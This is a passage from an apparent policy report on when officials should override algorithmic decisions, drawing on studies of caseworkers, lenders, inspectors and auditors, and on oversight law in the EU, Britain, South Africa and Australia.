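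Caseworkers used the predictions to give more attention to people with good prospects. When the model predicted a short spell of unemployment, they were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. They didn't do the same for people with long predicted spells, and assignments to programmes hardly changed.

Arni and Körtner think caseworkers put extra effort into the people who are supposed to find work quickly because they could be blamed if those people don't. If a jobseeker is still unemployed after six months, his caseworker can normally say that it was a difficult case, but that excuse is much weaker if the model predicted he would need only two. In Kentucky, by contrast, a recommendation seems to have protected judges from blame because it was advice on what to do, whereas the Fribourg caseworkers received only a forecast of the result.

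When caseworkers didn't see a prediction, they gave the people they themselves expected to find work fast no more meetings than anyone else. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that caseworkers prefer easy cases. It makes the explanation about blame more plausible, though meeting records can't show what caseworkers were worried about.

The caseworkers misdirected their effort if the goal was to help the jobseekers most in need, but they may not have if the goal was to help those who would benefit most. The jobseekers who got extra attention left unemployment sooner, and for jobs that paid no less. The experiment doesn't show whether the same meetings would have done more for people with worse prospects.

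The model also predicted very poorly, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own guesses. Caseworkers would usually have lost little by ignoring it.

### What jobseekers know about themselves

Much of what a caseworker learns in a meeting comes from the jobseeker. Van den Berg and colleagues' *Predicting re-employment* (2023) compares forecasts from a machine-learning model, caseworkers and jobseekers of whether newly unemployed people in Germany would find work within six months. The jobseekers' forecasts sometimes contained information that the model's lacked, and so, to a lesser extent, did the caseworkers'.

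This suggests that an agency could get some of the value of an override by asking people about their prospects and giving the answers to the model. The Swedish service already asks jobseekers whether they expect to find a job or start studying within three months, but the answer isn't among the model's 26 inputs. But jobseekers may answer less honestly when their answers decide whether they have to attend a course. Someone who wants to avoid coaching has a reason to sound optimistic, and it is easier to mislead the agency on a form than in a conversation with a caseworker who can ask for the employer's name and the start date.

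As Rambjer points out, the German study also doesn't account for the effect of caseworkers' own decisions, a problem it shares with other comparisons of forecasts with outcomes. If a caseworker expects a man to struggle and gets him onto a good course, he may find work because of it, and her forecast will count as wrong. None of the three forecasts is about benefit, either. A man may know that he has little chance of a job but not whether a course would change that.

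### Ranking people for housing

Homelessness services face the same choice with higher stakes and fewer places. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) reports that services in North America increasingly use predictive models to assess how vulnerable each client is and decide who gets help first. Such a model might estimate someone's risk of chronic homelessness, which measures their need but not how much a particular kind of housing would help them.

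Whether ranking people by need or by benefit changes who gets help depends on what the service can offer. Suppose Carol has an 80% chance of still being homeless in a year if she gets no help, and Dan has a 40% chance. Three months of rent would lower Carol's risk only to 75%, because she also needs daily care, but it would lower Dan's to 10%. A permanent flat with a support worker would lower Carol's risk to 20% and Dan's to 10%. If the service has one flat, Carol ranks first by both need and benefit. If it has three months of rent, Carol ranks first by need, but Dan ranks far ahead by benefit. Under Rambjer's formula, Carol should get the rent money only if the weight on need is above about 0.38.

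A single vulnerability ranking puts Carol first for both the flat and the rent money. A caseworker may have a good reason to override it by offering Carol the flat and giving Dan the rent money. The caseworker may also know facts that no score includes, such as that the flat is up two flights of stairs and the next client on the list uses a wheelchair.

Moon and Guha examine a service that sorts people into ranked categories and fills its places from the top category down. Everyone in the categories it can fully serve gets a place, and people in the next category share whatever is left. Their analysis is mathematical and doesn't test a real housing system, but it shows why shortages make rankings feel unfair.

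Suppose there are two groups of 100 homeless people. The top category contains 20 people from the first group and 10 from the second, and the middle category contains 40 from each. With 70 places, the service houses everyone in the top category and half of the middle one, or 40% of the first group and 30% of the second. With 30 places, it houses 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. The gap is 10 percentage points in both cases, but people in the first group go from a third more likely to get a home to twice as likely. If the top category had contained only one person from the second group, and the service could house only that category, people in the first group would be 20 times as likely to get a home as people in the second.

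Nobody in this example treats two people in the same category differently, and the model's ranking hasn't changed. A caseworker who sees that most people turned away belong to the second group might reasonably suspect the model of bias and start moving members of that group up. Moon and Guha instead describe reserving a share of places for each group, which would limit the gap between the groups openly and wouldn't depend on which caseworker a person meets.

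Moving someone up the list also takes a place from somebody else, which isn't true of releasing a defendant. The 80 people in the middle category share 40 of the 70 places. If a caseworker moves one person from the bottom category to the top, they share 39, and each of them loses just over one percentage point of their chance of a home. The caseworker meets the person she has helped but probably none of the 80, and the loss to each of them is too small to notice. If 20 caseworkers each do this twice, the middle category has no places left.

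## Overrides in lending, inspections and tax audits

A bail judge usually sees a defendant once, for a few minutes, but a supplier may have sold to the same shop every month for years, and a pollution inspector may have visited the same factory a dozen times. This repeated contact gives suppliers and inspectors soft information, meaning facts that no database holds. For example, a supplier might know that a shopkeeper pays late every August but always pays. If soft information makes overrides worthwhile anywhere, it should do so in lending and inspections.

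Private companies made the lending decisions in the studies that follow, while public agencies ran the inspections and tax audits.

### Suppliers who could adjust a credit limit

Suppliers often let business customers pay weeks after delivery, which amounts to a short, interest-free loan. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 suppliers that bought credit advice from a company called Credit2B. The company used a neural network to predict whether each customer would pay on time, and turned the prediction into a recommended credit limit. In November 2018, a random half of the suppliers got a slider for raising or lowering the limit, with instructions to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other half still saw a fixed limit.

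Suppliers without the slider could also sometimes depart from the recommendation, though some needed a manager's approval. The trial therefore compared more discretion with less, and no group had to follow the recommendation every time.

The gap between the recommended limit and the amount lent grew 18% more among suppliers who had the slider than among those who didn't. Suppliers with the slider moved credit towards customers with lower scores, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, their payment defaults (bills that became overdue) fell 13% more than the other suppliers' did. The increase in their sales orders was also 68% larger, which is surprising after so short a time. The order figures rely partly on customers' own projections.

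The improvement in payments came mainly from private companies with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. Suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it when the customer was a publicly traded company or a private one on social media. Costello and colleagues think the model could already use what such companies put online. Suppliers knew about the private companies without accounts from dealing with them. In one recorded comment, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been decent enough to give it 45 days from the start.

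Payments got worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. The suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The model's builders trained it only to predict late payment, so its predictions did not account for the value of winning a customer.

These results are encouraging but rather fragile. The researchers didn't register their plan in advance, and one of them sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Customers who have just paid late tend to improve, so a supplier who moves credit towards weak customers could see better figures without any insight. The worse results for contested customers count somewhat against this explanation, because suppliers mostly raised those customers' limits.

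### Car loans with and without people

From 2013, one of the ten largest American car lenders tested fully automated lending by randomly sending each loan application either to an automated system or to a human underwriter, an employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) analysed about 2 million applications, which led to about 140,000 loans.

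The automated loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for loans handled by people. Their default rate was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%, even though their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher.

The published abstract of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the system performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse than the system on risky and complicated ones. One might instead have expected people to do best on unusual applications, where a thin credit file leaves the model with little to use.

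Some of the difference seems to come from the underwriters' desire to win loans. They were bidding against other lenders, and a low interest rate helped. The company required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Just below 125%, underwriters could offer risky borrowers competitive rates. They funded people with weaker finances and charged them less than the automated system would have. Three years later, the default rate on loans just below 125% was 8 percentage points lower for the system than for the underwriters.

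The profit figures cover only loans the company made, so they don't show which method earned more overall. Suppose that, from equal numbers of applicants, the system approves 60 loans of $20,000 and people approve 70. At the average profit rates above, the system's loans would earn about $349,000 and the people's about $370,000. The trial tested full automation, and the underwriters might have done better if they had been able to see and override the system's decisions.

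### Overrides by loan officers in China

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied actual overrides at a private Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company's model made every decision. The company then brought people back because a legal cap on interest rates had caused the model to refuse too many applicants. The model still uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

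The model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. The officers' changes increased profit in 52% of cases but reduced it on average by about 0.5% of the amount lent, so the average loss must have been larger than the average gain.

Officers did better when their comments showed that they had used soft information, such as whether an applicant's family would help him or why somebody was suing him. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the applicant, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. They also did worse when the industry was unfamiliar and, to a smaller extent, in the half hour before dinner. In the researchers' analysis, complexity and tiredness accounted for 38% of the total explanatory power and soft information for about 10%.

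The study wasn't an experiment. It covers only approved loans, so it can't assess harsh overrides that ended in a refusal. The profit the company would have earned by following the model's advice is also an estimate, because the company didn't follow it.

Telling officers to question the model may help them use their discretion better. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when they were encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. The caseworkers in Douglas County, by contrast, looked for faults in a score only when they already disagreed with it.

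### Race in mortgage decisions

American mortgage lenders usually get an automated recommendation from a system run by a government agency or by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy mortgages. The system can't use race or the applicant's neighbourhood. Lenders sometimes override the recommendation, and their own bias could affect when they do. Excluding race from the system is still worthwhile, because the professionals in the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

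In 2018 and 2019, lenders turned down about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Most of the difference reflected recorded risk, such as Black applicants' credit scores, which were on average more than 40 points lower. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compared applicants with the same automated recommendation and similar credit scores, debts and loan sizes. Lenders still refused Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than white applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. An earlier study, using data from the early 1990s, had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

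Some of the remaining gap may also have causes other than discrimination. Lenders see facts the researchers didn't, such as an applicant's savings. Bhutta and colleagues reasoned that if such facts explain the gap, it should be larger at lenders that apply stricter standards to everyone. They measured strictness by how often a lender refused white applicants with a given record, and found that the least strict lenders had almost no racial gap. Stricter lenders' loans also performed better than expected from the recorded facts, which suggests those lenders were using real information about risk.

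This is useful evidence, but it can't fully separate the two explanations. A lender that refuses hardly anybody can't have a large racial gap in refusals, however prejudiced its staff are. A strict lender has more opportunities both to use private information and to discriminate.

An earlier NBER paper, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, reached a harsher conclusion. It reports that lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than other comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this kind of estimate doesn't take credit scores into account. They did find signs that minority borrowers got worse service, which data on refusals wouldn't show.

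A lender that applies the same standards to everyone can also turn away more minority applicants. If it requires a higher credit score than the automated system does, it will refuse more people from any group with lower scores. Bhutta and colleagues question whether the stricter requirement is always justified when the government bears most of the risk of default.

### What carries over to public bodies

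Of the findings from private lenders, those about human limits probably apply best to public officials. A benefits officer also gets tired, meets unfamiliar cases, has targets and may know the applicant. The mortgage results may depend more on close supervision. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to better compliance with fair lending laws, and warn that discrimination could grow if enforcement relaxed. A public body that doesn't record or check its overrides shouldn't assume it would do as well.

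The profit figures apply much less to child protection screening. A lender can charge a risky borrower more, or accept some defaults in return for more sales, but a screener can do neither. A lender also bears much of the loss from its own bad loans, whereas a needless investigation mostly harms the family.

### Choosing which factories to inspect

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules require, so it chooses which plants to visit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested the value of letting it choose in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Of these, 481 were randomly selected for extra inspections, enough to reach the legal minimum, and the regulator had to assign these visits at random.

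The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance barely improved. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own visits. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it thought dirtiest ten times. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that a random inspection cost a plant only about half as much as an ordinary one.

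Duflo and colleagues then simulated different ways of choosing which plants to inspect. Inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Discretion helped a lot here, especially compared with bail, where most judges in one city seem to have done worse than random selection would have.

A model could still choose better than the regulator, even though the regulator beat a lottery by that much. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can visit 20. Random visits would reach two of the ten on average. If the regulator's choices reach six, a model would have to reach more than six to be an improvement. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring could improve the choice of plants, whether people or a model made it.

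### Assigning cases in Peru

An agency also has to decide which staff member gets each case, and managers may know things about their staff that aren't in any file. Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, tested this in 2023, when it had a backlog of legal cases against companies. A case expires if the agency doesn't finish it within nine months of bringing charges, or twelve with an extension.

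*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a trial with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Managers assigned cases to 39 analysts, and an algorithm assigned them to the other 56 using each case's complexity, its deadline and the expected time for each stage, while keeping workloads even. The algorithm was a scheduling tool, unlike the predictive models used in courts, and no group of managers could override it.

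By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases that managers assigned and 37.8% of those that the algorithm assigned. After adjustment for differences between cases and analysts, the algorithm lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The evidence for this effect is only moderate, with a p-value of 0.07 in the study's most careful test. Fines and appeals were about the same in both groups, so there was no sign that managers sped up the work by lowering its quality.

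The managers seem to have matched cases to analysts better than the algorithm did. They were 15 points more likely to give a complex case to an experienced analyst than to a less experienced one, compared with 3 points for the algorithm. The algorithm's disadvantage also came mainly from complex cases.

Ferreira and Cermeño León see this as evidence of managers' tacit knowledge, such as who writes well or copes with pressure. But the researchers took analysts' experience from the agency's personnel records, so a better algorithm could have used it too. The algorithm in the trial could make little use of it, because the agency hadn't yet hired 34 of the analysts when it drew up the lists. Managers may also have had soft information, but the trial doesn't show how much it added. Managers also had fewer analysts than usual to consider, which may have made their choices unusually good.

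The trial separately tested suggested completion dates, which analysts were free to ignore. Showing a date on a case raised the chance of finishing it on time by about 4 percentage points. The effect was about 5 points when managers had assigned the case and close to zero when the algorithm had, though that difference could be due to chance. Some of the gain may have come from analysts doing the dated cases first and delaying others. Even so, suggested dates are an easy way to use an algorithm's forecast while managers still assign the cases.

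### Choosing tax audits in Senegal

Tax inspectors may have more useful soft information than most officials, because evaders try to keep the truth out of the records. An inspector who passes a busy restaurant every evening has reason to doubt a return that reports almost no customers, but a model that uses only tax returns doesn't include what the inspector saw.

In Senegal, Bachas and colleagues (2025) compared audits selected by inspectors with audits selected by a transparent risk-scoring algorithm. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite this study and the Indian one as evidence that removing officials' judgement can reduce performance, particularly when officials know relevant things that the data don't fully capture.

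Comparing firms chosen by inspectors with firms chosen by an algorithm can be misleading if inspectors carry out both sets of audits. Suppose each list contains 20 evaders among 100 firms. Inspectors might find 16 evaders on their own list because they follow up their suspicions, but only 10 on the algorithm's list because they don't understand why those firms were chosen. The inspectors' choices would then look better, although both lists were equally good. An agency could reduce this problem by not telling auditors whether an inspector or the algorithm selected each firm.

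### When local knowledge pays

Much of the contrast between these studies may come from how much people knew beyond the data. Credit2B's suppliers dealt directly with their customers. The car lender bought its loans from dealerships, so its underwriters probably never met the borrowers. The underwriters were allowed to use soft information but had little opportunity to collect any, much like bail judges who decide from a short report.

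People also need to find out when they are wrong. A supplier learns within weeks whether a customer has paid, but loan defaults can take much longer to show up. Among car loans just below the 125% line, Jansen and colleagues found no clear difference in defaults between the human and automated loans after one year. The 8-point gap appeared only after three years, by which time an underwriter could have repeated the same mistake hundreds of times. A pollution inspector learns quickly about the plants she visits, but nothing about those she skips.

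Rewards affect whether officials use what they know for the agency's purposes. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly judging its officers by the default rate on their loans as well as the number they approved. Afterwards, soft information improved their decisions more, and personal connections harmed them less. But tiredness and complicated applications harmed their decisions more, perhaps because officers now had more to think about. Favouritism can justify giving public officials less discretion. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite studies in which reducing discretion helped, including one on deciding who gets cash transfers.

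Finally, officials look better when the alternative is weak. In India they were compared with a lottery, and in Peru with software that drew up lists for people the agency hadn't hired. Credit2B had more than 15 years of payment data, and extra discretion there helped mostly with companies about which little was public. An agency whose inspectors beat a crude scoring rule has good reason to let them override it, but should repeat the comparison when it gets a better model.

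## What the law and fairness to the individual require

Many lawyers and philosophers think a public body shouldn't jail someone or stop her benefits without considering what she has to say, even if listening to her doesn't improve its forecasts. They see accuracy as one consideration among others. If it were the only one, a bail judge who does worse than random selection shouldn't override a model.

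### The argument from individual justice

The argument starts from the claim that the state owes it to each person to consider their own circumstances before making a serious decision about them. A score can't meet this duty, because it describes how other people with the same recorded facts behaved. So someone must be able to hear the person's reasons and override the score.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the underlying idea individual justice. It means judging each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and he argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. More data wouldn't solve the problem. Aaron's 34% is the failure rate of earlier defendants with five points, and if the model also used his job and address, it would still be comparing him with a group, only a smaller one. Geddes (2022), in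 *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues similarly that predictive algorithms in court are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

Courts have sometimes accepted part of this argument. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider a risk score but not treat it as the deciding factor. It also required a written warning that the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.

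One objection is that officials generalise too. The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that decisions which look individual usually rest on unstated generalisations. When Aaron's judge trusts his employer's promise, she relies on what she has learned about employers and promises. If that is all she is doing, she is making a forecast like the model's, probably from fewer cases.

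This is a good reply to the idea that people can judge without generalising, but someone still needs to listen, because some of the reasons people give matter even though they aren't evidence for a forecast. Suppose Aaron missed last year's hearing because he was in hospital. People who missed a hearing for that reason may well miss later ones as often as anyone else who has missed a hearing, in which case his risk is still 34%. But he did nothing wrong, and a judge might reasonably think it unfair to jail him partly because he was ill.

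A more difficult objection is that discretion treats like cases differently. Binns himself warns of inequity if people working with algorithms apply individual justice inconsistently. Suppose 100 people miss a deadline for renewing a benefit, 20 of them because they were in hospital. A computer that stops every payment treats all 100 alike, which is unfair to those 20. If officials can make exceptions, but only half of the officials accept a hospital stay as an excuse, about ten of the 20 will keep their money. The other ten can now complain that people just like them got an exception, but they are no worse off than under the computer, and ten people are much better off.

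Discretion is harder to defend if the ten who keep their money are all white, or all know how to write a persuasive letter. It is also harder to defend when places are limited, as with housing, because the person who loses a place may have equally good reasons and no chance to give them.

Fairness to the individual supports lenient overrides much better than harsh ones. A defendant who asks a judge to consider his circumstances isn't asking her to look for new reasons to jail him. A judge who detains someone despite a recommendation to release may have good reasons, but they usually concern public safety, so it is fair to ask whether she predicts accurately.

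### When a statute gives the official a choice

In Britain and many other common-law countries, if a statute gives an official a choice, administrative law forbids her to treat a policy as if it had already settled every case. Lawyers call this fettering her discretion.

The leading British case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. The ministry could give companies grants for new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen, which had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, challenged the policy and lost. Lord Reid said that a body with many similar applications could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as it would listen to anyone "with something new to say".

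The same reasoning should apply to a risk score. An official can lawfully follow the score in nearly every case, so a low override rate doesn't prove that she has fettered her discretion. But if the statute says she "may" stop a payment, and her computer stops it before she can consider an objection, the agency has probably broken the rule.

In Australia, a 2022 change in the law gave officials a choice about whether to cancel certain jobseekers' payments, but the automated process carried on as before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found the cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*.

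The rule against fettering protects only choices that the legislature has given to officials. A legislature can make a formula binding, and then there is no discretion to fetter. Anyone who objects to the formula has to rely on constitutional, human rights or data protection law.

### What current laws ask of the human

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Authorisation by law is usually the most important exception for public bodies, so much of a person's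 protection depends on the safeguards in the authorising law.

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could lose their protection because one company calculated the score and another acted on it.

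The Court didn't say how much reliance on a model is too much. A court would need to look at what the official did in each case, because an override rate can't settle the question.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used for public benefits, credit and policing. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

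These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A benefits formula written by an expert committee could therefore fall outside Article 14, but Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply.

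Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed most significant automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so having a clerk approve results without looking at them isn't enough. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

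In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. The safeguards include testing, trained operators, human oversight, and timely human review for people harmed by a decision. However, agencies can grant waivers, and the memorandum doesn't bind states or counties, which run most bail courts and child protection hotlines.

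Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which also covers only federal bodies, requires officials to rate a system's likely impact from level I to level IV. A computer may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The government last revised the directive in June 2025 and gave existing systems a year to comply.

None of these laws requires an agency to show that its officials' overrides improve decisions. The AI Act comes closest because it requires *effective* oversight, but a system's maker can meet much of Article 14 with a well-designed interface and good instructions.

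### Green's criticism, and a defence

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, so the policies offer false reassurance and help agencies justify using flawed algorithms. He also argued that the policies shift responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose the algorithm to the frontline staff who use it.

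The experiments on automation bias support the first part of this criticism. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his research, in which people who got direct answers from an AI came to depend on it more over time and then missed even obvious errors. He warns policymakers not to assume that a human who is present is exercising judgement.

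An agency can shift the blame for a model's errors onto the official who reviews its decisions. Suppose an official reviews 100 cases a day, with four minutes for each, and the model is wrong in five of them. She catches two, which may be all anyone could catch at that speed. If one of the other three ends badly, the agency can point out that a qualified person approved it.

The best defence of the rules is that they let claimants help officials find the model's mistakes. People in the experiments had to spot those mistakes unaided, but a claimant with a right to be heard can tell the official where the error is. Checking a letter from a hospital is much easier than guessing that one might exist.

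Staff need the power to override a score when they notice something wrong. Allegheny's screeners investigated many families that a faulty system had given low scores, and they could do so only because the scores weren't binding. Requiring an official to make the decision and give reasons for it also gives a court something to review.

But this defence works only when somebody has a reason to complain and is able to. A man who loses his benefits may contest the decision if he isn't too ill or discouraged, but a small child whose family gets a wrongly low score can't, and her abuser has no reason to. Green's criticism therefore still largely holds in child protection, and agencies need evidence that their screeners can spot such cases.

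Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get democratic approval before they start. An agency that did this could still let officials override the model, but it couldn't cite their power to do so as evidence that the model is safe.

### South Africa's reviewers and the missing evidence

About 8 million South Africans receive the Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 a month to adults with almost no income. Computers check each applicant's bank account and several government databases for signs of income above R624 a month. These checks are not a predictive model, but they raise the same question about what a human can change.

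In 2020, 2.1 million people failed the database check because they appeared in the records of the unemployment insurance fund. According to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*, the agency that runs the grant later said that up to 85% of those rejections, or nearly 1.8 million, may have been mistaken. The bank check was flawed because it could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for someone else, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

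Rejected applicants could appeal to a tribunal of human members, but they couldn't submit evidence that wasn't in their application. Suppose a woman's sister sends her R700 to buy food for their grandmother, and the bank check counts it as income. The application form gave her no way to upload a letter from her sister explaining the payment. She can't submit one on appeal either, so the tribunal has no reason to use its power to overturn the decision.

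Campaigners told an appeal court in August 2026 that the databases wrongly excluded 33% of people and that the tribunal rejected 99% of appeals, as Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. These figures come from one side of the case. But we would expect reviewers who see only the information the computer used to reject a very high share of appeals, however many deserve to succeed.

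The campaigners, a think tank called the Institute for Economic Justice and the #PayTheGrants movement, had won in the High Court in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the judge accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud and mistaken payments. But he held that these safeguards must be reasonable and fair, and that the state can't use them to save money by excluding eligible people. He defined income as money that someone receives regularly from work, business or investments. He also struck down the ban on new evidence, the rule that people could apply only online, and the provisions for database and bank checks.

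The government had conceded that appeals were too narrow, and argued that a wider appeal would correct other errors. Twala replied, when discussing the online form, that the delay before an appeal would harm applicants. This is a strong point about any system in which applicants are heard only after a decision, because someone who can't afford food this month gets little help from a fair hearing in four months.

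The ruling goes further than the argument from individual justice requires. Under that argument, the agency could still check bank accounts as long as somebody could hear the applicant's explanation and act on it. Twala declared the provisions for the checks invalid instead of requiring human review. This is understandable given how many mistakes the checks made, but it leaves the agency with fewer ways to detect people who do have an income.

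The old rules still apply for now because the government's appeal suspends the High Court's orders (Sowetan, *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant*, 2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It had not ruled by late November, when the government said it couldn't finalise a new income support policy until the court did (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026).

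allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* reports that between 3 and 13 million more people could qualify if the ruling stands, and that the annual cost could rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion. Much of the increase would come from other parts of the judgment, which rejected the income limit and the grant amount as too low.

### Australia's assessors and the fixed result

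Australia's system for allocating home care to older people has the opposite fault. The assessor hears everything the person has to say but can't change the result.

Since November 2025, aged care assessors in Australia have entered what they learn from an interview into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level, and another sets their priority in the queue. There are eight levels of ongoing support, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a mistake of one level can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Assessors still help plan a person's care and approve some services, but only within the limits the algorithms set.

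Guidance from May 2025 told assessors that they could adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the decision to remove this power was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before that guidance.

The rule against fettering discretion doesn't help here because officials must classify people by the method that the legal rules prescribe, as an internal note in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explains. The department also insists that the tool is a set of rules and not artificial intelligence. Even if that is true, an assessor who agrees that a woman needs more help still can't give it to her.

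The government removed overrides mainly to get consistent results across thousands of people. This is a serious aim, because officials with discretion do sometimes treat similar people differently. But the algorithm's results are only as consistent as the answers it receives. If one assessor would record that a man can shower alone and another would record that he can't, his level may depend on who visits him.

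There is also little evidence that the tool's consistent answers are right. Its designers based its levels on experts' estimates of how much support people would need, and the Hindustan Times found no public evidence that anyone had tested the levels against the care people went on to need. About 800 people had asked for a review by April 2026, but we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many had good grounds.

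In October 2026, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report that called the department's administration of the system unreasonable. He said a reasonable person would lack confidence that it was fair and consistent, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. One family had complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a ten-to-eleven-month wait. Anderson recommended changing the law so that assessors could override the result in appropriate cases. His case rests on fairness and on the lack of good evidence for the tool. As SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* points out, his investigation didn't measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy, so it can't show whether overrides would make funding levels more accurate on average.

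The department has suggested that assessors are at fault when the tool gives a bad result, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Green worried that officials would take the blame for errors they had the power to correct but couldn't realistically spot. These assessors may spot an error at once, but they can take the blame for it even though they have no power to correct it.

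In August 2026, the department introduced a way for assessors to reopen and amend an assessment. Critics quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* called it a workaround. It is useful if somebody has ticked the wrong box. But if every answer is correct and the level is still too low, an assessor can raise it only by entering something she doesn't believe. Such hidden overrides would favour people whose assessors are willing to enter inaccurate answers.

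When assessors think a result is wrong, they can also refer it to the department. Anderson doubted this was enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects to open a further review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. The government's independent review of the assessments is due in the first half of 2027.

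The opposition introduced a bill in June 2026 to restore assessors' power to overrule the algorithm, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). In November, a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides at the point of assessment, one of 19 recommendations listed in Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Until Parliament acts, an assessor who disagrees with the algorithm's result can ask someone else to review it but can't change it herself.

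## How to design rules for overrides

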